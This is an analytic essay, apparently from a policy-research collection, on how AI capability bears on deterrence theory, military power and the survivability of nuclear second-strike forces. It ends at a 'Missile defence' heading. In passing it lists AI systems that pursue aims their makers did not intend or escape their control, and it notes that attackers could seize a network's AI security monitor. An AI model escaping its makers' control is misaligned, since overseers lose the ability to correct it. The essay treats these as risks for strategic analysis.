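# How the capability of AI systems should shape deterrence strategy and its targets

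## What does it mean to aim deterrence at AI?

Deterrence is the practice of persuading another party not to act by making it expect failure or unacceptable consequences. States practised it long before nuclear weapons existed, but most of the theory dates from the first two decades of the Cold War, when American strategists were working out how threats could prevent a Soviet attack. More recently, writers have applied that theory to artificial intelligence (AI). Some want to deter a rival from attacking with AI. Others want to deter it from building the most advanced systems at all; one such proposal, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), relies on each state's expectation that rivals would sabotage its bid for AI dominance. These two aims call for different threats over different acts, and a threat that suits one may do nothing for the other.

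### How a deterrent threat works

Deterrence is usually divided into denial and punishment. *Understanding Deterrence* (Mazarr, 2018), a RAND Corporation survey, explains that a denial strategy makes an act infeasible or unlikely to succeed. The usual example is an army that could defeat an invasion. Punishment leaves the act possible but adds a penalty, such as economic sanctions or nuclear escalation, which may fall far from the place under dispute. *Deterrence and Defense* (Snyder, 1961) tried to join deterrence and defence in a single theory. The two overlap in denial, because the troops that discourage an invasion are the same troops that would fight it.

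According to Mazarr, most of the classic studies rate denial as more reliable than punishment. Troops in an invader's path are hard to misread, whereas an invader may think that fear of escalation will stop the defender from carrying out a threat of punishment. Denial does not have to be complete to deter. Snyder judged in 1959 that American forces in Europe could not hold any ground that the Soviet Union wanted to take with its full strength, but he thought they still helped to deter it. An attack would have killed Americans and put American prestige at stake, and it would have had to be large, which made a quick seizure with little warning harder.

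A simple inequality captures most of this. Let p be the rival's estimate of the chance that its act succeeds, and B what it would gain. Let q be its estimate of the chance that the deterring state carries out the threat, and C the cost that it would then suffer. A rival that weighs expected gains against expected losses holds back when

qC > pB

Denial lowers p, the rival's chance of success, and punishment raises C, the cost of retaliation to the rival. Credibility, the rival's belief that the threatening state is both able and willing to act, is q. Potency is the size of C relative to B, the rival's gain from success. Suppose the gain is worth 100 units and the rival thinks it has an even chance of success, so pB is 50. If it also sees a one-in-four chance of retaliation, the cost must exceed 200 to deter it. A defence that cuts its chance of success to one in ten lowers that threshold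 to 40.

Every term on both sides is the rival's own estimate, which is why Mazarr calls perceptions the dominant variable. He also points out that leaders usually compare an attack with their other options, which may look terrible. If a state expects to lose L by holding back, the condition becomes qC > pB + L. With L at 30 in the example above (and no extra defence), C has to exceed 320 rather than 200. Mazarr's cases are Japan in 1941 and Iraq in 1990, whose leaders believed that their rivals were squeezing them towards collapse, and few threats outweigh a loss that large.

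There is one more term, and it is easy to forget. Thomas Schelling, in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, observes that "One more step and I shoot" deters only if the listener also believes that stopping will save him. Let r be the chance, in the rival's eyes, that the blow falls even if it behaves. Then the condition is

(q − r)C > pB + L

and when r is as large as q the left side is zero, so that a threat of any size deters nothing. Schelling draws the consequence for surprise attack: an enemy who thinks that an attack is coming anyway has more reason to strike, and to do it sooner. Assurances keep r low, and concessions can bring down L. Mazarr uses the wider word dissuasion for a strategy that combines them with threats, and in his view almost every successful case contains some reassurance.

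Governments don't make decisions as neatly as the inequality suggests. Mazarr describes leaders who have already decided, for domestic or geopolitical reasons, that they must act, and who then convince themselves that p is high. Even a clear military advantage may not deter such leaders.

Credibility depends on capability and will. Will is harder to show, above all in extended deterrence, where a state promises to protect others. During the Cold War, people doubted for decades whether the United States would "sacrifice New York for Paris". States usually address such doubts by making it harder for themselves to back down, with a public commitment, a treaty, or troops stationed where an attacker would have to kill them. Schelling thought that a state that escapes one commitment makes its others less credible. Mazarr reports that later research has largely discredited the broad version of that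 idea, in which a state builds a general reputation for toughness that it can draw on in any dispute. Leaders mostly consider whether this defender would act in this case, although recent dealings with the same rival can affect their judgement. A state therefore cannot assume that firmness in one dispute will make its threats believable in another.

### Compellence, preemption and preventive attack

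Deterrence is meant to keep a rival from starting something. Schelling coined the word compellence for threats meant to make a rival do something, and he said the two differ in timing and in who has to move first. A state that deters prepares its threat, as if laying a minefield, then waits indefinitely and hopes the rival never acts. A state that compels has to move first, and often it must keep hurting the rival until the rival gives way, so it needs a form of pressure that it can itself tolerate for that long. It must also set a deadline that leaves the rival enough time to comply but is not so distant that the rival has no need to.

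Compellent demands are also vaguer than deterrent ones. "Do nothing" is clear, but "Go back" doesn't specify how far, and the rival has to trust that the first concession will not bring a second demand. In AI, warning a rival not to begin a certain project is deterrence, while demanding that it dismantle a system it already has is compellence. A demand to halt work in progress falls between the two. The instruction is clear enough, but it needs a deadline, and the rival must visibly give in.

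Preemption and preventive attack are uses of force rather than threats, although writers on deterrence often mention them. A state preempts when it strikes first against an enemy that has already chosen war and whose attack has begun or is very credibly imminent. In a preventive attack, the attacker chooses the moment because it fears what the other side may be able to do later. Either can follow when a deterrent threat fails. If a state threatens to bomb a weapons programme and the rival stops, no bombing takes place. If the rival carries on and the state bombs, that is a preventive attack, whatever the state called its policy beforehand. A state that has resolved to bomb in any case is not practising deterrence, because the rival cannot avoid the attack by stopping.

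### The act and the strike target

"Target" has two senses in AI deterrence, and people often confuse them. The deterred act is the behaviour that a threat is meant to prevent. The strike target is the asset that the threatening state would attack if it carried out the threat.

Suppose State A threatens to disable one of State B's naval ports with missiles if B uses AI to mount a cyber attack on A's electricity grid. The deterred act is the cyber attack, and the strike target is the port. The port has no part in the attack, and disabling it would not restore A's electricity, so the threat is pure punishment. It works, if at all, because B values the port. A could instead threaten to disable the servers from which B runs the attack. This would change the strike target but not the deterred act, and it would add some denial to the threat, because hitting the servers might stop the attack.

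A threat to answer a cyber attack with missiles crosses from one domain of warfare into another. RAND regards cross-domain deterrence as successful when an opponent has no incentive to start a conflict in any domain or to escalate one, whether within the same domain or into others. Crossing domains gives the threatening state more targets to choose from, which helps when the rival has few computer networks worth hitting. But it also makes the threat less clear. In Schelling's account, the preparations for an ordinary deterrent threat tend to show what is forbidden. Nobody could misunderstand what the Western garrison in Berlin was there to resist, for example. Missiles within range of a port don't show that an attack on electricity grids is forbidden, so State A has to explain the connection and State B has to believe the explanation.

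Attribution is another difficulty for the port threat. Lawrence Freedman, in *Introduction—The Evolution of Deterrence Strategy and Research* (2021), notes that cyber operations and the use of proxies often hide who is responsible. Deterrence by denial still works to a degree in such cases, since a well-protected grid resists any attacker, but deterrence by punishment fails because a state must know whom to punish.

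Sometimes the deterred act and the strike target coincide. If a state threatens to strike a rival's weapons factory to deter it from building a weapon, carrying out the threat also prevents the building, at least for a while, so the strike is denial. If the state runs short of factories it can reach and turns to ports or power stations, it has moved from denial to punishment, and the rival may keep building despite the damage.

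### Four levels of AI

What a state might want to deter depends on the kind of AI in question. Four levels cover most of the debate.

| Level | What marks it out | What a rival might fear |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Narrow military systems | Software for one task, such as picking out vehicles in drone footage or guiding a missile | A particular weapon or sensor that works better |
| General frontier models and agents | The most capable general-purpose models of their time, and agents that use such models to carry out long tasks with software tools | Help with many kinds of attack from a product that also has civilian uses |
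| Systems that automate AI research | Many AI systems that design their successors without human researchers, a process known as intelligence recursion | A lead that grows faster than others can respond |
| Superintelligence | AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks | A decisive advantage, large enough to impose one state's will even on nuclear-armed rivals, or a system that its own makers cannot control |

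There is no sharp boundary between the second and third levels. A model that is good at programming is already somewhat useful in AI research, so systems can move from the second level towards the third without anyone intending it. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches human performance across a wide range of tasks, has no fixed row in the table because authors define it differently. A loose definition puts it at the second level and a strict one at the third.

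### Building, possessing and using

At each level, a state can try to deter others from building a system, possessing it, or using it in a particular way.

Building takes time and, for frontier models, a great deal of compute, the processing capacity that specialised chips in data centres supply, so outsiders might in principle notice and interrupt it. The nearest precedent is nuclear non-proliferation. The United States tries to dissuade certain states from developing nuclear weapons, and Mazarr describes its method as a mixture of threats, mostly non-military, and benefits for states that accept limits. Such benefits matter for AI because a state that gives up building a general model also gives up its civilian uses, all of which count towards B in the inequality.

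A rival can possess an AI system without building it. Training produces model weights, a set of numbers that a thief can copy, and anyone with the weights and enough compute can run the model. A threat against building a system therefore doesn't cover theft. A threat against possessing one would, but it is harder to make. Once a rival holds the weights, demanding that it delete them is compellence rather than deterrence, and inspectors can't easily verify that no copies remain. The rival also has to trust that it won't face further demands after deleting them.

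A threat to retaliate only if an AI system is used restricts the rival least. The rival may build and keep the system as long as it does not use it to, say, attack a hospital network. Nuclear-armed states already have roughly this arrangement, in which each tolerates the other's arsenal but threatens to retaliate if the other fires. The red line, the stated or implied point at which the threatening state would act, can then be an event with visible effects, though the victim may still have to find out who caused it.

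But threatening a rival over its use of AI assumes that the victim could still retaliate afterwards. Nuclear powers rely on second-strike capability, the ability to answer with nuclear weapons after absorbing an attack. If a state believed that a rival's AI could disarm it in a single attack, its threat to retaliate would deter little, and it would have a reason to draw its red line earlier, at possessing or building the AI. Much of the disagreement over where to aim deterrence at AI is about whether that belief is justified, and at which of the four levels it becomes so.

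### Seven conditions, with Taiwan as the example

David Abecassis, writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an organisation concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, has turned the older literature into a checklist. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) draws on Mazarr's survey among other works, and its seven conditions for successful deterrence amount to the following:

1. The rival cannot take the unwanted action without crossing the red line.
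2. The deterring state can monitor the red line.
3. It can communicate the red line clearly.
4. The rival believes that the deterring state has the capability to act.
5. The rival believes that it has the will to act.
6. The cost threatened outweighs the net gain that the rival expects.
7. The rival responds sufficiently to costs and benefits.

The last condition asks for much less than perfect rationality. The rival's leaders need only take consequences into account when they decide.

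Abecassis introduces his terms with the example of the United States, often with allies, trying to deter China from invading Taiwan. The unwanted action is a large-scale military attack, and the implicit red line is the start of one. The threat combines possible military intervention with severe economic consequences, so it includes both denial and punishment. MIRI does not assess the case condition by condition, but Mazarr and Schelling provide enough material to attempt it.

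An invasion meets the first condition almost by definition, since China cannot launch a large-scale attack without starting one. The condition is harder to meet if Washington wants to prevent China from gaining control of Taiwan by any route. Schelling remarks that blockades generally do little harm on the first day and not much more on the second. A blockade of Taiwan would also offer no obvious moment for a response. Schelling also describes salami tactics, in which a state advances by steps too small to justify retaliation. In one of his examples, from the 1950s, President Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, announced that an attack on the small island of Quemoy might or might not bring an American response, depending on whether it looked like a prelude to an assault on Taiwan itself. That left Beijing room to design a move that was plainly not such a prelude. Mazarr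 sees the same problem in China's present grey-zone campaigns, which are hostile acts that stop short of major war.

Monitoring is comparatively easy here, because an army cannot cross a sea in secret. But the United States has chosen not to communicate clearly, under a policy of "strategic ambiguity" about what it would do. Mazarr gives reasons to worry about such vagueness. In Korea in 1950 and over Kuwait in 1990, Washington declined to spell out its threat, and both times the aggressor persuaded itself that it could present the world with an accomplished fact. He grants that explicit threats create military obligations and can provoke the conflict they are supposed to prevent. Schelling saw some use in uncertainty, because a state that sometimes reacts when it doesn't have to makes small probes less inviting. But Freedman holds that deterrence works best with unambiguous red lines, established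 over time and tied to vital interests.

Defending Taiwan raises the usual problems of extended deterrence for both capability and will. The United States would have to project force across an ocean, close to the attacker's own territory, and China's leaders can doubt whether it would accept a war with a major power for somebody else's sake. Whether the sixth condition holds depends on how much China's leaders want the island and what they think would happen if they waited. Leaders who expect their chances to fade also expect to lose something by waiting, the L of the earlier inequality, so deterring them takes a larger threat. The seventh condition depends on who the leaders are. Mazarr contrasts cautious leaders, who are fairly easy to deter, with men like Saddam Hussein, whose wishful thinking made deterrence a constant struggle, and concludes that a threat has to fit the beliefs of the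 state being deterred.

The checklist has no separate entry for assurance, although Schelling and Mazarr both treat it as part of any effective threat. This omission matters in the Taiwan case because China's leaders might fully believe in American power and resolve, and think the threatened sanctions would be ruinous, but still see no reason to hold back if they expected the same sanctions whatever they did about the island.

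## How does a more capable AI system become military power?

The threat from a rival's AI model with a high test score is harder to judge than the threat from an army crossing the Taiwan Strait, because a model on its own cannot find or sink a ship. In its summary of a discussion about AGI, the Federation of American Scientists (2026) noted a persistent gap between the usual measures of AI progress and the capabilities that matter most for national security. To have a military effect, an AI system has to be reliable enough to use, and armed forces have to connect it to their sensors and weapons and deploy it on a large scale. It also has to keep working once the enemy has adapted. Even then, it may not change the outcome of a campaign.

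### From capability to reliability

One widely cited measure of capability is the time horizon, devised by METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models. For *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR times skilled professionals as they attempt a set of software tasks. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a logistic curve relating the agent's success rate to the time the professionals took. The 50% time horizon is the task length, measured in professionals' time, at which the curve predicts a 50% success rate for the agent.

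In May 2026 METR estimated that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the American company Anthropic, had a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours, meaning that it could complete tasks of that length about half the time. The 95% confidence interval was 8.5 to 55 hours, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the model's 80% horizon, the length of task it can complete four times in five, as 3 hours and 6 minutes. That is about a fifth of 16 hours.

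A curve through those two points shows how fast tasks would shrink if a user demanded more. With t as the human time in hours, and taking 16 hours as the exact 50% horizon, it is roughly

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/16)^0.84)

which gives a 90% horizon of about 70 minutes and a 99% horizon of about four minutes. The last number is only an illustration. METR publishes no 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, all very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

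METR also warns that a 16-hour horizon doesn't mean an agent can work alone for 16 hours, since the number describes the difficulty of a task and agents usually finish faster than people. It considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable because only five of the 228 current tasks are that long. The human times come from people new to the project, so they probably overstate how long an experienced insider would need. The tasks are mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cyber security, and METR expects horizons for other economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

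The tasks are also self-contained, and a program can score each result. METR found that agents do worse when tasks are messier or when people judge the work as a whole. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the paper that introduced the metric, lists irreversible mistakes, limited resources and unclear criteria for success among the features that make a task messy, and an air strike has all three.

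Errors also accumulate. If a strike depends on five independent judgements, each correct 80% of the time, all five are correct in only about a third of cases. But real failures are often not independent. METR tested an agent based on GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours. The agent always succeeded on about a third of the tasks, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running such an agent again doesn't help with the tasks it always fails, and an enemy who discovers which tasks those are can exploit them.

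How reliable a military system needs to be depends on the consequences of a mistake. A cheap drone that misses half the time may still be worth launching, and a hacker whose first attempt fails can often try again. But an 80% success rate would be intolerable in a system that warns of nuclear attack.

### Integration, scale and the enemy's response

A reliable model has no military effect until someone connects it to hardware or infrastructure, as Dumbacher points out in *The Path of Most Resistance* (2025). The gains can be large when this works. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used the Maven Smart System to run its targeting process with 20 people, compared with 2,000 for the same work in 2003. Maven is a platform from the company Palantir that combines data from many sources for commanders.

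CSET then looked at two other jobs that similar software might speed up: resupplying artillery units with ammunition, and planning daily air sorties, which follows a decades-old 72-hour timeline. In both cases, getting the data was a bigger obstacle than writing the software. Much of the necessary data existed only at individual units, often in PowerPoint slides or in spreadsheets that each unit had designed for itself, and a better model would not change that.

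Integration can also expose faults that matter less in a laboratory. In a US Air Force exercise, human crews competed against teams of humans and machines to choose a weapon for each target. The machines generated more options faster, but The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* reports that they also hallucinated, producing plausible but false answers. A government may also lose access to a model it has already integrated. In early 2026 Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, failed to agree terms of use with Anthropic, declared the company a supply-chain risk and gave military contractors six months to stop working with it.

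The number of chips, drones and trained staff also limits how much military power a country can gain from AI. RAND's economic model of AGI competition separates the gap in the quality of two rivals' technology from the gaps in how intensively they deploy it and how much hardware they have. A country could have better technology but deploy it less intensively and have less hardware. Organisation also matters. Black (2026), in *Strategic Implications of Deploying Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, expects AI's effect on the balance of power to depend on culture and doctrine as well as technical progress, and CSET treats technology as one of four elements in a military revolution, alongside systems, operations and organisation.

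Meanwhile, the enemy adapts. When Scharre (*Four Battlegrounds for Artificial Intelligence*, 2024) visited Ukraine, most drones on both sides were remotely piloted and useless without a link to their operators, so jamming that link was an obvious response. Drone makers then connected drones to their operators with fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming cannot affect, and by late 2025 discarded cable lay across Ukrainian fields. China is preparing for the same kind of contest. *To China's War Planners, AI is Just Another Thing to Deceive* (Singer and Graham, 2025) reports that the People's Liberation Army (PLA) trains troops in "counter-AI warfare", teaching them to change how vehicles look to cameras and radar and to feed false data to an opponent's systems. These methods could work even against a model that scores very well on data that no one has manipulated.

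Some uses of AI skip most of these steps. An agent can attack computer networks through software alone, and AI can speed up AI research inside its developer's own data centres. METR draws its tasks from these fields, so a long time horizon is better evidence about hacking or intelligence recursion than about artillery. A state that mainly fears the first two has more reason to watch model capability directly.

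### RAND's four competitions

Heitzenrater, Frelinger and colleagues (2026) study this contest of move and countermove in a RAND report, *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*. They divide warfare into four competitions and ask which side AI would favour in each. ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots* describes the results in detail.

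In the competition between quantity and quality, they expect AI to favour quantity. An aircraft without a pilot needs no life support or ejection seat, and an air force can store it for years like a missile. The RAND team illustrates the effect with Lanchester's square law, a model of attrition from the First World War, in which a force's strength S depends on the quality q of each unit and the square of their number N:

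S = qN²

Suppose that 300 advanced autonomous fighters, each nine times as lethal as its opponent, meet 950 cheaper drones. Under the square law, the fighters have a strength of 9 × 300², or 810,000, and the drones have 950², or 902,500, so the drones win with about 300 left. Germany's Me 262 jet had roughly a ninefold advantage over the American P-51 Mustang in 1945, and the RAND team thinks that no side is likely to do much better against a sophisticated opponent. A force three times as large is enough to cancel that advantage. The team estimates that China's crewed J-20 costs 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter similar to the experimental XQ-58 Valkyrie would, so a robotic force three times as large would cost less than two-thirds as much. But the square law assumes that all the aircraft on each side can use their weapons at the same time, which might not be possible for short-range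 drones with few bases near the fighting.

The second competition is between hiding and finding. Many people expect AI to help the finder. Opinio Juris' *Symposium on International Law and Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* (2026) quotes Christian Brose of the defence company Anduril, who predicted that hiding would become "far more difficult, if not impossible". The RAND team disagrees. It imagines "fog of war machines", AI systems that coordinate decoys, produce fake radio traffic and time troop movements for the gaps between satellite passes. The idea had already appeared in War on the Rocks in 2019.

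One of the team's arguments is that combining data from many sensors into one picture is NP-hard, which means that no known method is sure to solve every large case in a useful time. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because NP-hardness concerns the worst cases and an approximate picture may be good enough for aiming weapons. The team's stronger argument is that even a superintelligence cannot analyse information it does not have.

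The RAND team expects mission command to survive. Under mission command, senior officers set objectives and local units choose how to achieve them. The team does not expect a single AI general or swarms that decide everything for themselves. Headquarters and front-line units each know things that the other does not, and more capable AI at either end won't remove that difference. *Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management* (Matei and Reed, 2025) proposes using AI to manage the difference by condensing reports sent up the chain of command and distilling guidance sent down it.

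In cyber conflict the attacker has an advantage today, because one flaw in millions of lines of code may be enough to break in. AI could help defenders more than attackers if it removes flaws before anyone installs the software. But the AI tools then become targets too, and an attacker who takes over a network's AI security monitor may gain the whole network.

The report describes these findings as preliminary. If they are even roughly right, a state with a slightly worse model but more drones, better decoys and sounder software could be the more dangerous opponent. The report also suggests that the advantage may go to whichever side reorganises best.

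### AI in the war with Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and the war has produced an unusually large public record of AI in targeting. *US military relying on AI as tool to speed Iran operations* (Manson, 2026) cites Captain Timothy Hawkins, a spokesman for US Central Command (CENTCOM), which directs American operations in the Middle East. He said that AI did the first screening of incoming data and produced "points of interest" for human analysts, but did not make targeting decisions. On 11 March Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of CENTCOM, said that "a variety of advanced AI tools" had cut processes from hours or days to seconds, and that humans would always decide what to shoot. DefenseScoop noted that he did not name any system.

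Most of what is known about particular systems comes from reporting, much of it based on unnamed sources. People familiar with the operations told Manson that the military was using Maven and that Claude, running inside it, had become central to the campaign. According to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026), senior officials said that the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons. Sky News Arabia relayed a newspaper report that AI also helped to assess bomb damage and manage supplies, and said that Israel had used AI to analyse intercepted Iranian communications before it killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. There is even less evidence about the shorter war of June 2025. Iran's ambassador to the United Nations has accused the United States and Israel of using AI as an instrument of aggression in both wars, but he represents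 one of the belligerents.

It is also unclear how much AI affected the pace of the bombing. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and Cooper called the assault nearly double the scale of the opening attack on Iraq in 2003. But aircraft, munitions and intelligence have all changed since then, so the comparison cannot isolate AI's contribution.

One of the first day's strikes destroyed a girls' school in Minab. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) gives a death toll of 156 civilians, 120 of them children; earlier reports put it above 170. A preliminary American investigation found that the United States was responsible, according to *New York Times* accounts cited in TRT World's *US confirms use of 'advanced AI tools'*. Officers had apparently used old intelligence. The school had been separate from a neighbouring military base since 2016,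 but military databases still listed the site as an active target. It is unsettled whether AI contributed, and the Pentagon had still not released its findings in late November. With or without AI, a database error can lead to a strike on the wrong building, and faster processing leaves less time to notice the mistake. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that AI which merely copies existing military tasks can speed up such errors.

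The war also shows how the last step, from battlefield performance to a campaign's outcome, can fail. By the end of the first month, American and Israeli forces had struck 13,000 targets. In July, Cooper told the White House that the list of targets "had been mostly exhausted", according to sources cited by the news site Axios. Nearly nine months after the war began, Iran was still attacking American forces in the region and the few oil tankers that used the Strait of Hormuz. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, told O'Connor that leaders had confused speed and scale with victory. AI may have helped American and Israeli forces find and process targets quickly, but their failure to win was not due to a shortage of targets.

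A state planning its own defence might draw a different lesson from the same events, because the attackers killed Iran's supreme leader on the first day. A government that fears losing its leaders or its main weapons in a single surprise attack has to care about the first 24 hours, even if it expects the attacker to be stuck in the same war nine months later.

### Power away from the battlefield

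Military strength is only one route by which AI could change the balance between states. In CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, assumes that AGI exists or is about to, and proposes five mechanisms through which the United States or China might gain or lose power:

1. An economy that grows faster and can produce more.
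2. A firmer hold on the information that people around the world receive.
3. Military abilities that armed forces do not have today.
4. AI systems that, on a large scale, pursue aims their makers did not intend or escape their makers' control.
5. Knock-on effects in politics.

Stokes calls his method informed speculation. He doesn't think that building AGI would automatically bring dominance, because the system would still have to perform specific valuable tasks better or more cheaply than the alternatives. He expects that in some cases turning AGI into power would prove unworkable.

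Few of these mechanisms involve a specific act that a threat could deter. A threat against using AI to attack covers much of the third mechanism, but it does nothing about economic growth, which could pay for a larger army years later without any hostile act. No government would choose to lose control of an AI system, so a threat against misuse cannot prevent that accident, although a threat against building the system might.

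Stokes also finds that AGI is rising among Beijing's priorities but does not guide China's AI community the way it guides Silicon Valley. According to RAND (2026), the PLA treats integrating AI into its operations as central to what it calls "intelligentization", a top priority of Xi Jinping. If the American government watched only for a Chinese AGI project, it could miss a large change in Chinese military power built on less capable systems.

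### What to watch besides the model

Stokes recommends that the United States track both the inputs to AGI and the performance thresholds that frontier systems pass. For military uses, a deterring state also needs evidence about the later steps that turn AI capability into military power. The best evidence is hard to fake, such as factory output of drones and decoys. A rival can exaggerate the intelligence of its drones more easily than it can fake thousands of airframes and the bases and transport they require.

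Large exercises are also informative, particularly if several services share live data and one side tries to deceive the other's sensors. CENTCOM's public *Operation Epic Fury* page carries an Army video from March 2026 of an artillery brigade at Fort Knox using an AI-driven system to shorten the time between detecting a target and firing on it. An observer should check whether such a brigade can keep up that speed when its communications are poor and its data are false. Smaller targeting staffs, common data formats across units and the same software in many headquarters would suggest that a force has overcome the obstacles CSET found.

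Official statements deserve less weight, because a government may have reasons to boast or to conceal. GovCIO Media's *Iran Strikes Showcase American AI, Drone and Cyber Advances* reported that, after the first strikes on Iran, Cooper praised AI war planning for letting his forces engage targets at "the speed of thought". But CENTCOM's fact sheets on the equipment used in the war left out Maven and mentioned "special capabilities we can't list here!", according to the Washington Examiner's *Iran war is a harbinger of future AI-powered warfare*.

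What a rival does over the first weeks of a war reveals more than the number of targets it strikes on the first day. A deterring state should look at whether the rival checks the damage and corrects its target lists, how quickly it replaces lost drones, and whether its systems still work after the enemy changes tactics. This evidence arrives late, and it may come from a war against a much weaker opponent. A state that waits for it before drawing a red line may be too late to deter the rival from deploying those systems.

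## Could AI undermine the nuclear forces that deter war?

A state that waits for wartime evidence of what a rival's AI can do takes its greatest risk with its nuclear forces. If the AI could help find and destroy all of them, the state would learn this only after losing them, when it could no longer retaliate. This ability to retaliate, called second-strike capability, deters nuclear war because, while both rivals have it, a nuclear attack by either would be suicidal.

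In *The New Era of Nuclear Weapons, Deterrence, and Conflict* (2016), the American political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press use "counterforce" to mean strikes that disarm an enemy by destroying its nuclear weapons. Strategists call a counterforce attack that destroys every weapon a "splendid first strike".

Survivable forces also make a crisis less dangerous, because a government that can retaliate later does not need to fire immediately. A government that might lose its missiles within the hour has reason to fire on the first warning, or to let local commanders decide whether to fire, and both make accidental war more likely. A state can therefore be safer when its enemy's missiles are hard to destroy.

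Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, asked in *Foreign Affairs* in 2025 whether AI would end nuclear deterrence. They explained their reasoning to 80,000 Hours in *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence* (2026). To prevent retaliation, an attacker could destroy the weapons before launch, which means finding submarines and mobile launchers, disable the network that carries the order to fire, or shoot down the missiles in flight.

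### Finding submarines

Seawater blocks radar almost completely, and only low-frequency sound travels far in it. Modern submarines are also very quiet. In 2009 a British and a French missile submarine collided in the Atlantic.

AI could help find submarines by combining faint signals from sonar, magnetic detectors and satellite radar, and by steering underwater drones that patrol for months. But Stefanick (2025) explains in *Undersea nuclear forces* that any detector has to trade missed submarines against false alarms. Searching a large area involves thousands or millions of decisions an hour about whether a sound is a submarine or noise. At a million decisions an hour, a system that mistakes noise for a submarine once in every 10,000 decisions reports 100 nonexistent submarines an hour. Operators can make the system less sensitive, but then it misses quiet submarines. Better algorithms improve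 the trade-off, though Stefanick doubts that new signal processing will make up for submarines getting quieter.

Submarines also move, so one may slip into water that the searcher has already covered. If T is the time needed to sweep an area once, the standard formula for a random search gives the chance of detection after time t as

P = 1 − e^(−t/T)

The chance of finding a given submarine is 63% after one sweep time and 95% after three. Russia plans a fleet of ten Borei-class missile submarines. If all ten were at sea and the attacker had an independent 95% chance of finding each, it would have only a 60% chance of finding them all, and it would have to keep tracking the ones it had found while it searched for the rest. According to Winter-Levy, a single submarine can carry up to 200 warheads, so missing one would ruin the attack.

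Satellite radar is less useful for finding submarines than people sometimes claim. According to *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability* (Fetter and Sankaran, 2024), a shallow, fast submarine raises surface waves of 10 to 20 centimetres, which a radar might detect in its highest-resolution mode if its operators already knew where to look. A submarine moving at 5 knots at a depth of 100 metres produces no detectable waves.

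The defender can add to the confusion cheaply, for example by playing a recording of a submarine through an underwater loudspeaker. China and Russia keep their missile submarines in bastions, waters near home that they can guard with mines, aircraft and their own sensors. New sensors are easier to install and maintain there than off a distant enemy's coast, so Stefanick expects the technology to help the defender more than the attacker. He judges that missile submarines will remain reliable second-strike forces for at least 20 years.

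His case is strongest for American submarines, which have tens of millions of square kilometres to hide in. He says the survival of China's submarines depends partly on how many attack submarines the United States assigns to trail them. Submarine concealment has also failed temporarily before. Between the 1960s and the 1980s, the US Navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through a gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain to reach the open Atlantic.

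### Tracking mobile launchers

Russia and China also put missiles on large trucks, which hide under netting or in tunnels and move at night or under cloud. Finding them is better suited to AI, because it requires recognising a known object in more images than human analysts can examine. An attacker only needs to narrow a truck's location to an area small enough to cover with nuclear warheads, and doesn't need to see the truck at the moment of impact.

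If a launcher moves at speed v and the last sighting was t hours ago, it could be anywhere within an area of about

A = π(vt)²

If a missile truck travels at 60 kilometres an hour, an attacker relying on a ten-minute-old sighting has to cover about 310 square kilometres. If the sighting is half an hour old, the area is nine times as large. Trucks mostly keep to roads, which reduces both figures. AI that processes images faster shrinks the area by giving the attacker more recent sightings. Driving faster enlarges it, which is why Winter-Levy lists this among the countermeasures.

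The main limit has been the supply of images. Optical satellites need daylight and clear skies, and over land they have both only about 30% of the time. Fetter and Sankaran checked a year of weather at four American submarine and bomber bases and found that a satellite could have seen all four at once less than 1% of the time. Radar works at night and through cloud, but it is expensive. The Congressional Budget Office estimated in 2007 that 21 large radar satellites would cost $33–46 billion to develop and build, and could image a given area 20–40% of the time. Raising that to 75% would take 88 satellites, with each extra one costing about $1 billion. Thomas MacDonald's MIT thesis, *Hide and Seek*, estimated that a system able to track launchers would cost a few hundred billion dollars.

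The high cost of satellite surveillance may not protect launchers for much longer. The Finnish company ICEYE builds small radar satellites for $5–10 million each, but each surveys ground about 100 times more slowly than the satellites in the 2007 study. Matching 88 of those would take roughly 8,800 small ones, which would cost $44–88 billion, excluding launch. For comparison, SpaceX alone had more than 5,800 satellites in orbit by April 2024.

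The countermeasures look more durable. In the 1980s the Soviet Union worked on a missile launcher that looked from outside like an ordinary articulated lorry. No camera, however sharp, could have distinguished it from the hundreds of thousands of real lorries. States can also stretch netting over roads, build decoy launchers or, in a crisis, attack the satellites. They need not reveal any of these measures in peacetime, so a classifier trained on peacetime images may have had no examples of the disguises used in wartime.

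Studies disagree about how vulnerable mobile nuclear missiles are. FPRI's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020) found that the United States and others were increasingly able to attack mobile nuclear forces. MacDonald, in *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space* (2023), disputes this kind of argument, saying that existing studies assume crews operate their launchers badly and so vastly underestimate how hard the launchers are to track.

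### Missile defence

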